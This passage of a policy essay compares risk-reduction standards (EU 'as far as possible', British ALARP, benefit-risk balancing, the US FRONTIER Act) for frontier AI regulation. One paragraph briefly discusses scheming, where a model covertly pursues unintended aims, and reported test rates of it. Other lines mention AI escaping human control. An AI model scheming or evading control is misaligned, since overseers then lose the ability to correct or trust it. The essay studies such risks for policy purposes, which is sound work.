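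Parliament's public health committee has since largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. The Commission expects final adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

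### The same words in the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it took much of Article 9, on risk management, from medical device law. Providers of high-risk AI systems would have to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, add control measures for the risks they could not eliminate, and inform users. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk had to be "judged acceptable". But the Commission left out device law's definition of "as far as possible", which refers to the benefit-risk ratio.

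Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude from the omission that the Commission meant AFAP narrowly, with no allowance for a safeguard's cost or the usefulness it removes. They cite the Commission's 2010 objection to the device standard. That history makes their reading plausible, but they concede that the reason for the omission is unclear. The Commission may instead have found a ratio built around patients hard to carry over, because a patient usually shares in the benefit of a device, while a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system does not benefit from it.

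Fraser and Bello y Villarino mainly object that AFAP gives developers no stopping point, because they can always add another measure. Companies will stop somewhere anyway, and a rule that forbids them to consider cost gives them a reason to hide how they chose the point. The decision then passes to standards committees and industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that either has the legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

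The argument about stopping is strong, but the evidence that device makers hide cost-benefit analysis is weaker. It includes a consultant's advice to put the economic impact of risk in "a separate document". That may be a way to conceal the analysis from auditors, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino believe. But ISO 14971 excludes business risk from its scope, so a company with nothing to hide would also keep separate files.

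Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend replacing AFAP with *reasonableness*, a concept from negligence law. A developer would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and the usefulness lost by taking it. Since companies gain by resolving doubts in their own favour, Fraser and Bello y Villarino want the test to favour safety, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise. They also want regulators and affected groups to take part in the judgement. A later article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, also connects the Act's concept of acceptable residual risk to ALARP.

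The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both tried to soften the Commission's text. The Council wanted to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur", and to those that a provider could reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The first limit would have been a serious mistake for catastrophic risk, because it would have excluded improbable disasters, however large. Parliament replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". It also wanted residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant.

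The Act that became law in 2024 combines these drafts. Article 9 uses Parliament's wording to require providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development. Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act omits Parliament's "reasonably" and its reference to stakeholders. The Act keeps the Council's limit to risks that providers may reasonably mitigate or eliminate, but not the Council's phrase "most likely to occur".

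Lawyers can therefore still argue about whether cost counts, because "reasonably" suggests that it does and "technically" suggests that it doesn't. The Act also doesn't specify what makes a residual risk acceptable. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards work, says that defining acceptable residual risk is a key task under the harmonised standard for AI risk management. That would leave the choice largely to the kind of committee whose legitimacy Fraser and Bello y Villarino question.

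Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff or police use to assess evidence. It does not cover general-purpose models as such; the Act sets separate duties for those. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool must manage the tool's risks, but Article 9 would not require the model's developer to reduce the chance that someone uses the same model to make a weapon.

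AI-enabled medical devices may soon fall outside its direct scope too. According to Medical Device Network, Parliament voted on 26 March to move the device regulations to another section of the AI Act's first annex, although further legislative steps remained. Only a few provisions of the Act would then apply directly to these devices, and the Commission could write AI requirements into device law where needed, according to a recital reproduced in proposed amendments from CPME (2026), which represents European doctors.

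### The duty applied to frontier AI

No law yet applies AFAP to frontier models as such, but a legislator could extend it to them. A developer could follow the literal or technical version without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, which is an advantage because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. It would need to know only that a safeguard lowers the risk. For example, testers can show that a second filter stops attacks that get past the first, even if nobody can tell whether this cuts the annual chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to 0.5% or from 0.01% to 0.005%.

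It fails when a safeguard lowers one risk and raises another. A model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to attackers, but also to the defenders who would have repaired those flaws. To decide whether the refusal reduces risk overall, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of both effects. The 2017 definition also requires a judgement of benefits.

Under AFAP, developers also cannot use cost as an excuse, at least on the literal and technical readings. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that a strict rule may discourage companies from settling every doubt in favour of saving money. But even a rich company has limited time and skilled staff. A duty to do everything possible gives no guidance on whether to strengthen defences against theft or biological filters first, and the order matters if the model is already in use.

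If regulators ease this problem by accepting the state of the art, they tie the duty to leading developers' choices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so as not to fall behind OpenAI. If several leading companies did the same, they would lower the state of the art and, with it, the legal duty. The best current practice may also be inadequate because the field is young. A device maker can draw on decades of tested protections against electric shock, but nobody has comparable experience with models that might evade human control.

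The word "possible" causes the greatest difficulty. A developer can always choose not to train or release a model, and either choice removes the risk it would have added. The developer can also wait another year for better safeguards. Taken literally, then, AFAP is a ban on frontier AI. A ban may be the right policy, but legislators should argue for it openly rather than enact it through a phrase about risk reduction.

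To avoid a ban, the regulator has to specify which activity the developer may continue, and that choice largely determines what the duty requires. Suppose a developer describes its activity as publishing a model's weights. It cannot monitor what people do with their own copies, so monitoring is not technically feasible and the duty does not require it. If the regulator instead describes the activity as helping customers write software, the developer can do that through its own service, where monitoring is feasible and therefore compulsory. A developer allowed to choose the description would have good reason to choose publishing weights.

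The benefit-risk ratio would not solve this problem. An electrosurgical unit has a narrow purpose, so a surgeon can tell when a weaker current has made it useless. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and almost any restriction makes it less useful to someone. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, for example, vaccine researchers lose some help. The developer could therefore claim that almost any further safeguard would worsen the ratio, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

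AFAP sets no upper limit on the risk that remains, so a developer may meet the duty in full and still leave the public in great danger. In an invented example, one company's model carries a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and the company leaves out a feasible safeguard that would cut it to 1 in 1,000,000. Another company has a far more capable model with a 1 in 100 annual chance, and adds every feasible safeguard, which cuts it to 1 in 1,000. The first company breaches the duty and the second meets it, even though the second company's model is 100 times as dangerous.

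## Risk as low as reasonably practicable

The British duty to reduce risk explicitly allows for cost, but it is still unclear whether the European duty to reduce risk as far as possible (AFAP) does. Statutes express the British duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable", while engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a short introduction from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, treats the two phrases as essentially the same test.

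### The duty in British law

The test comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* reports that the Board said shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of every such road, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

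The Court of Appeal found for the widow in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". Only "a gross disproportion between them" excuses the owner. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before any accident, so neither side can argue from hindsight.

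Asquith's test does not let a company refuse a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth, as ordinary balancing would. Because the company has to prove its case, any doubt counts against it. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, 2020) quotes another passage from the judgment, to the effect that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

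The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty from mines and factories to almost every employer. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects anyone else the business may put at risk. Breaching the duty is a crime, and section 40 makes the accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, explains the duty to its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). A company must deal with risks it can reasonably foresee and control or influence, including those from outside the business. Whether the company can afford a safeguard is irrelevant, and small firms must meet the same standard as large ones.

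### Three regions of risk

Like AFAP, ALARP sets no upper limit on risk by itself. HSE added one after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them for nuclear power (HSE, 1988) and extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001).

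The scheme divides risks into three regions. A risk is *unacceptable* if even people in the most dangerous jobs, such as deep-sea fishing, would find it too high. It is *broadly acceptable* if it resembles the everyday risk of crossing a road or taking a train. Risks between the two are *tolerable*, and the company must keep them ALARP. HSE gives rough figures for the boundaries, and ONR has turned them into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites.

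ONR explains that ALARP is a legal duty separate from the scheme and applies in all three regions, although the usual diagram suggests that it applies only in the middle one. A company whose risk is already broadly acceptable must still add a cheap safeguard, but inspectors will rarely press it to do so. A company in the unacceptable region may have done everything reasonably practicable and still face demands for urgent action. If an ageing plant's risk is intolerable, ONR expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative.

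This combination handles the two imaginary AI companies described earlier better than AFAP does. The company with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of catastrophe would still breach its duty if it left out a cheap and effective safeguard. The company with a 1 in 1,000 chance might fully meet the duty, but a regulator could still find its risk unacceptable. However, the upper boundary is set by regulatory policy, not the 1974 Act, so the protection depends on a regulator having the power and the will to enforce the boundary.

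### Good practice before arithmetic

Most companies never calculate whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. Inspectors first ask whether the company follows *relevant good practice*, the controls that usually reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* likewise treats established good practice as the main way to meet the duty. The most authoritative sources of good practice are codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards, and then unwritten industry custom. ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which it considers more than the law requires.

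Good practice comes first because, for a familiar hazard, engineers and regulators have already compared costs with risks many times. It is also harder to manipulate, since an inspector can see whether a tank has a relief valve, while a cost-benefit analysis depends on uncertain figures that the company chose. ONR therefore does not let a company use such an analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to reject good practice unless the alternative is at least as safe. Even where the analysis is useful, it cannot be the company's only argument.

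The minimum standard also rises over time. When operators review an old plant, ONR expects them to compare it with modern standards, including those introduced after the plant was built. They do not always have to rebuild, but they must look for partial improvements.

No statute mentions relevant good practice, so a company may choose another method that meets the duty. It then has to explain what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it. ONR wants companies to begin with the safest option and justify each step away from it. If a company began with the cheapest option instead, others would have to argue for every added safety measure.

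### The test as a formula

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses gross disproportion as a ratio of costs to benefits. With the benefits written out, a company must add a safeguard unless

C / (H × V) > D

Here C is the cost of the safeguard, H is the expected harm it prevents over its life, V is the monetary value of preventing one unit of that harm, and D is the *disproportion factor*. If D were 1, this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

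HSE has no formula for D and leaves it to judgement in each case, but D should rise with the level of risk and the severity of a possible major accident. At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE's former director general John Locke suggested a D of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. Inspectors of nuclear and other hazardous sites have used similar rules of thumb ever since, which have no legal force.

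Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people living nearby, and its probability is 1 in 10,000 per year (all figures here are invented). An automatic shut-off valve would reduce the probability to 1 in 100,000. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, the valve would avert 0.00009 × 20 × 25 = 0.045 expected deaths. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £90,000. The valve costs £400,000, about 4.4 times the benefit. The company would not have to fit it under ordinary cost-benefit analysis or with a factor of 2. With a factor of 10, the company would have to fit the valve at any cost up to £900,000.

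ONR lets companies count lost profit as a cost, but only the extra loss that the safeguard causes. Suppose the company adds £600,000 for production lost while it installs the valve. The ratio rises to about 11, which appears to excuse the company from fitting it. But if the plant was going to close for maintenance anyway and the valve adds one day at £40,000, the ratio is only 4.9. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous installations, the company must also subtract its own gains, such as avoided damage to its plant, from the cost. If good practice at similar plants already includes the valve, the company must fit it or something equally safe, whatever the ratio.

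British ministers may soon change the disproportion factor, D. A judgment in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum* called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, as quoted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, proposed replacing the test with what is "proportionate". In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define that term in legislation without reducing protection. Protection would be hard to maintain if "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, because the company in the example could then leave out the valve. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of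 the promised risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission had challenged the British duty itself five years before it objected to the device standard. In Case C-127/05, *Commission v United Kingdom*, it argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" breached the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work. Article 5(1) of that directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning cost. Article 5(4) lets member states limit employers' responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided with all due care. In the Commission's view, Britain had added another exception, because a British employer could escape liability for an ordinary, foreseeable danger by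 proving that further precautions would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The British government replied that Article 5(1) established who had the duty, and did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. It also argued that the exception was narrow, because employers had to prove that they had done everything reasonably practicable. It added that Britain had a good safety record by European standards.

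The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the exceptions in Article 5(4) did not imply such liability. The Commission had also argued that the British wording narrowed the duty itself, apart from any question of liability, but the Court found that the Commission had not proved this.

The ruling makes it harder to argue that European safety law can never allow cost to limit safety duties, but it doesn't settle the dispute over devices. The Court ruled partly on the Commission's failure to prove its case, and did not approve such a limit in general. The wording also differed, since the workplace directive required employers to "ensure" safety, while the device directive required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" in a fixed order. A manufacturer must also satisfy the device rules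 before selling anything, whereas much of the workplace case concerned employers' liability after something had gone wrong.

Device makers had a stronger case than Britain in that the recitals to their directive allowed for economic considerations, while the preamble to the workplace directive warned against subordinating safety to purely economic ones. But their version of ALARP, in the 2007 device standard, was harder to defend than Britain's because it might excuse an unprofitable manufacturer from a cheap safeguard, which British regulators would not allow.

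### The case for ALARP in frontier AI

ALARP would give AI developers a point at which they could stop reducing risk, whereas a literal AFAP would amount to a ban. Under ALARP, withholding a model is one safeguard among others, and its cost is the profit the developer gives up. The developer would have to withhold the model if the risk were large enough, but not merely because withholding it was possible. ALARP also helps developers with limited staff set priorities, since they can begin with the safeguards that reduce risk most for the effort.

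Starting from the safest option would also make it harder for a developer to avoid a safeguard by redefining its activity. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would first have to explain why it could not offer the model through its own service, where it could monitor users. The duty would also cover misuse by outsiders that the developer could foresee and do something to prevent.

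If AI were regulated the way the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites, a developer could not defend a missing safeguard by pointing to the cures its model might discover or to the danger of a rival country moving ahead. ONR regards national considerations such as decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on" as outside its authority. That may change, because the UK government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. An AI regulator with similar powers would have to decide how much extra danger the public should accept for the sake of growth, which is a different question from what a safeguard costs.

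Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, bring ALARP into the debate about *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries without the risk management that went with it. Researchers typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe largely because of decisions engineers made long before the final tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards from the start, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

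One example from Feakins and colleagues concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept what is left as residual risk. Under ALARP, the developer would first have to ask what else could reduce the remaining scheming, and show that the burden of each rejected measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The reported rates measure behaviour in tests, so the developer would also need to judge how likely that behaviour is to cause harm in use.

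Whether a measure is reasonably practicable also depends on when the developer considers it. Before training, a developer might remove dangerous virology papers from the data fairly cheaply. Afterwards, the same improvement might require retraining the model, and the developer could call the cost grossly disproportionate. A duty that began only at release would therefore reward companies for waiting. ONR expects companies to compare options at each stage of design, and it treats the duty as lasting as long as the risk does.

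### Objections and replies

Some AI risks have no obvious upper bound on severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They propose ALARP as a solution because a developer could still release the model once the cost of further risk reduction became grossly disproportionate. This does not work arithmetically, because if the harm averted is infinite, the ratio of cost to benefit is zero for any safeguard that lowers the probability. No cost is then disproportionate, and ALARP becomes as demanding as a literal AFAP.

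A better reply is to give the harm a finite value, however large. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. A safeguard that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth $80 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to $800 million on it. The test gives an answer again, but nobody can measure so small a change in probability. ONR also expects nuclear operators to protect future generations as well as the present one, and counting them would raise the figure much further. For harms on this scale, asking qualitatively what more the developer could do is more useful than applying the formula, and the decision whether to run the risk at all should rest on the upper limit.

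A second difficulty is that frontier AI has little settled good practice to serve as a minimum. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Without them, safety decisions depend more on cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues consider poorly suited to such decisions when uncertainty is great, and to harms that are hard to quantify.

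For a novel hazard, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from whatever good practice exists and expects a more detailed argument from first principles, with a record of the options the company considered. An AI regulator could borrow controls against theft and insider threats from other high-hazard industries, and publish guidance as evidence accumulated. It could also refuse to recognise a common practice that did not reduce risk enough, so leading developers could not weaken the duty by lowering their own standards. This protection would disappear if developers themselves decided what counted as good practice, and the UK government now wants nuclear companies to take the lead in identifying good practice in their industry.

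Costs are harder to check, because only the developer knows most of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a release by three months to strengthen safeguards would halve a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The delay would avert 50 expected deaths, worth $500 million at $10 million each. If the developer would lose $2 billion in profit, the ratio of cost to benefit is 4, and a factor of 10 would require the delay. If it claims it would lose $6 billion, which an outsider would struggle to verify, the ratio is 12 and it may release the model at once.

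The burden of proof gives a partial answer, since a developer that cannot support its figure has not shown gross disproportion. A regulator could ask for internal forecasts, count only profit lost for good, not sales that are only delayed, and compare the developer's costs with those of competitors that use the same safeguard. This requires access to the company's accounts and staff who understand them. Even honest figures cause a problem, because delaying the most profitable models costs the most. Koessler and colleagues treat the weight given to the cost of safeguards as a value judgement, and in ALARP much of that judgement lies in the choice of D. For catastrophic risks to the public, a factor of 10 is probably the least that a regulator should consider.

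Companies can also use the formula to justify removing safeguards they already have, which engineers call "reverse ALARP". A developer might calculate that a filter costs $20 million a year and averts expected harm worth only $1 million, and then switch it off. The same arithmetic could justify never adding the filter, but a filter already in use is good evidence that it is practicable, and the low estimate of harm comes from the developer that wants to save the money. ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. An AI regulator could apply the same rule and let a developer replace the filter with something equally safe, but not remove it just to save money.

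That rule should still allow a developer to remove a safeguard that has proved useless or harmful, such as a filter that mainly blocks people who are repairing software flaws. Otherwise developers would hesitate to try new safeguards, knowing they could never remove them. Rules that only tighten can also lose political support. After 50 years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed abolishing a similar duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who called the duty "a fair idea" but said that in practice it forced companies into increasingly stringent measures and left "reasonable" ambiguous. Under the proposal, American nuclear companies would still have to meet numerical dose limits, with exceptions for some workers.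 If a government imposed ALARP on AI developers without an upper limit on risk and later repealed it, the developers would have no numerical limit to meet.

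## Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

ALARP takes little account of the good that a model might do. *Benefit-risk balancing* makes that good central: a regulator or company accepts a risk when the expected benefits of an activity outweigh its expected harms. In symbols, the activity may go ahead if

Σ pᵢbᵢ > Σ qⱼhⱼ

where p is the probability of each possible benefit b, and q is the probability of each possible harm h. Both sides need a common unit, such as money or years of life.

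### Three tests that people confuse

The phrase "benefits outweigh risks" can mean any of three tests. The formula above is the *total test*. Under the *safeguard test*, a company must add every safeguard that prevents harm worth more than the safeguard's cost plus the value of any benefit it destroys. This is ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1. Under the *ratio test*, a company must choose the version of its product that gives the most benefit per unit of harm. Read literally, the "benefit-risk ratio" in the 2017 device regulation could mean this test.

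Suppose a company can sell a new drug in three ways (the figures are invented):

| How the company sells the drug | Life-years gained | Life-years lost | Net gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To all patients | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 2.5 |
| To all patients, with a monthly blood test | 990 | 100 | 890 | 9.9 |
| Only to the patients who benefit most | 50 | 1 | 49 | 50 |

All three versions pass the total test, so the company could leave out the blood test even though it saves 300 life-years and loses 10. The safeguard test requires the blood test but no further restriction on sales, because that would give up 940 life-years of benefit to save 99. The ratio test favours the restricted version, which does patients as a group the least good.

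Economists usually recommend the version with the largest net gain. Here that is the version with the blood test, which passes both the total test and the safeguard test. But a legislature can enact the total test without the safeguard test.

### How regulators weigh a drug or device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the total test under strict conditions. Its regulations treat a device as safe when "valid scientific evidence" shows that the "probable benefits to health" outweigh the probable risks for the uses and conditions the maker specifies. For a new drug, FDA reviewers examine the disease, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how they can be managed. The European device regulation defines clinical benefit as a measurable effect on a person's health that matters to patients, and it requires manufacturers to consider alternative treatments.

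The FDA weighed the benefits and risks of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab twice. In a two-year trial the drug reduced relapses by about two-thirds, and the FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers withdrew it because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers then estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment. In June 2006 the FDA judged that the benefits outweighed this risk and let the drug return, but mainly for patients whom other drugs had failed, and on condition that every patient enrolled in a monitoring programme.

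Four conditions made that judgement possible, and a general-purpose AI model meets at most one of them in full:

1. **The person at risk gets the benefit.** A natalizumab patient faced the infection in exchange for fewer relapses. With a frontier model, the people at risk are often not the ones who benefit.
2. **The regulator knows the use.** A general-purpose model has no single use, and users can disguise what they want from it.
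3. **Trials measure both sides.** A developer can run a trial of a model as a tutor or a diagnostic aid, but nobody can run a trial of engineered epidemics. Even 300 years of use without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual chance was below about 1%.
4. **Reviewers compare the product with the alternatives.** A regulator could do this for AI by comparing a new model with those already on sale and counting only the additional benefit.

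Drug regulators can also learn from their mistakes before as much harm is done. Natalizumab's makers withdrew it after a handful of patients developed a serious brain infection, whereas an AI catastrophe may come without a similar early warning.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, six members of Congress, three from each party, proposed a balancing test for frontier AI in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The test applies to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

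The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the "probability and magnitude" of both, and it sets no other test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, licensed private assessors would use this test as their benchmark.

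The definition sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $1 trillion in benefits, and an assessor values each death at $10 million, close to the figure that US agencies use. The benefits would then outweigh anything under 100,000 expected deaths, so a model with almost a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten million people could be acceptable. A more profitable or useful model could carry an even higher risk.

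The definition also includes no duty to reduce risk further. It counts mitigation as adequate once the benefits outweigh the risk, so a developer could leave out a filter that would halve the risk at almost no cost. ALARP would require the filter, and so would an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the filter itself.

The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count. An assessor could include the developer's profits, gains to customers abroad, military advantage or cures that might come decades later, or could exclude all of them. The definition refers to "anticipated" benefits without requiring the kind of scientific evidence the FDA demands.

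The bill also counts harms more narrowly than benefits. A harm counts only if a single incident could cross the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold and happens in one of the listed ways, such as help with a weapon or escape from human control. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate accidents that killed 40 people each, none of those 40,000 deaths would count against it. The bill also excludes harm from information that people could get from a source other than an AI model. No equivalent rule excludes benefits that people could get elsewhere. An assessor could therefore credit a new model with all the software it will write, including software that last year's model would have written just as well.

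Regulations could fix some of this. Under the US House of Representatives bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments and could require evidence of benefits or a comparison with existing models. A ceiling would be harder to add by regulation, because a developer could argue that it contradicted the definition in the statute.

A developer that failed the test would receive a list of corrective actions and have 14 days to describe its response. Section 5, which governs the assessments, sets penalties for breaking its procedures and for misrepresentation, but none for failing the test. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is "present or impending". That power depends on the risk alone, so a large benefit would not protect the developer. But a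 steady 1% chance of disaster each year may be hard to call imminent, and a developer could run such a risk for a long time under the more lenient test.

LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action by early September beyond its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. Because containment is a safeguard, the new language would not by itself change how much risk is acceptable. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

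On 2 November, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as proposed. It also covered a rival draft from Anthropic that would let the government ask a court to block a model only for "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of catastrophe. Safety advocates called that draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

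The bill has little time left to pass, because bills lapse at the end of each Congress. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Its members could reintroduce the bill with the same definition or a different one. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take.

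### The case for balancing

The weaknesses of one bill do not refute balancing in general. Defenders of balancing point out that delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths. Regulators who consider only a model's dangers leave those deaths out of their assessment, and nobody can identify the victims afterwards.

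Developers have recently had to make this choice. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Weighing benefits against risks can favor such a pause. Eight billion people are alive, so if a year's delay leads to 600,000 deaths, it saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 13,000. A delay could easily achieve that if developers use it to fix a serious flaw, but it might not lower the risk at all if they merely wait or if a less careful rival takes the lead.

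Defenders of balancing also argue that every other standard contains a hidden trade-off. The state of the art reflects what the industry was willing to spend, and ALARP depends on someone's choice of disproportion factor. A regulator who sets a limit of one in a million instead of zero has decided that zero would cost too much. Balancing requires the assessor to write the figures down, so others can dispute them.

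This argument locates the trade-offs correctly but leaves out their timing. A legislature that sets a limit weighs benefits against risk once, before any company has a finished product to sell. Case-by-case balancing repeats that decision for every model, when the developer has spent billions of dollars and has most to gain from a favourable answer.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related criticism of strict precaution. If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it can neither permit a technology nor ban it, because a ban may cause serious harm too. For example, a country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Precaution seems to give clear guidance only when people consider some risks and ignore others.

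Balancing can also justify stricter regulation than a government now has. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that US agencies prepare cost-benefit analyses when they propose a rule, so nobody analyses a decision to do nothing. For several catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, he thinks officials are neglecting measures that would pass a cost-benefit test even with current methods.

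Livermore concedes that those methods need work. Analysts usually *discount* future harms, counting them for less the later they occur. At a rate of 7% a year, they would value $1 trillion of damage a century from now at only about $1.2 billion today, or about $52 billion at 3%. And if analysts put a value on extinction by adding up the value of everyone now alive, they leave out everyone who would have lived later.

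### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

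Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of life. Let g be the growth rate, δ the annual chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should continue while

g > δ × v, or equivalently v < g/δ

With Jones's numbers, g/δ is 10, so society should stop when v reaches 10. He puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year. As people grow richer, v rises because another car matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

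The stopping time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by the parameter γ. If γ is 1, v rises by only 0.1 a year and society runs AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If AI carried a 2% annual risk instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is below today's v, and society should not use AI at all.

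These results make it hard for balancing to give one authoritative answer. A small change in γ changes the acceptable chance of extinction more than sevenfold. Economists disagree about the value of γ, with 1 and 2 both common choices, and no test of an AI model can measure it.

Longer lives change the acceptable risk even more. In a second version, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate as well as raising growth, and asks what one-off chance of extinction people should accept in return. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable chance rises from about 5% or less to between 25% and 30%, because extra consumption loses value much faster than extra years of life as people get richer. A developer that promises to cure ageing could use the same reasoning to defend a very dangerous model, and nobody could check the promise before release.

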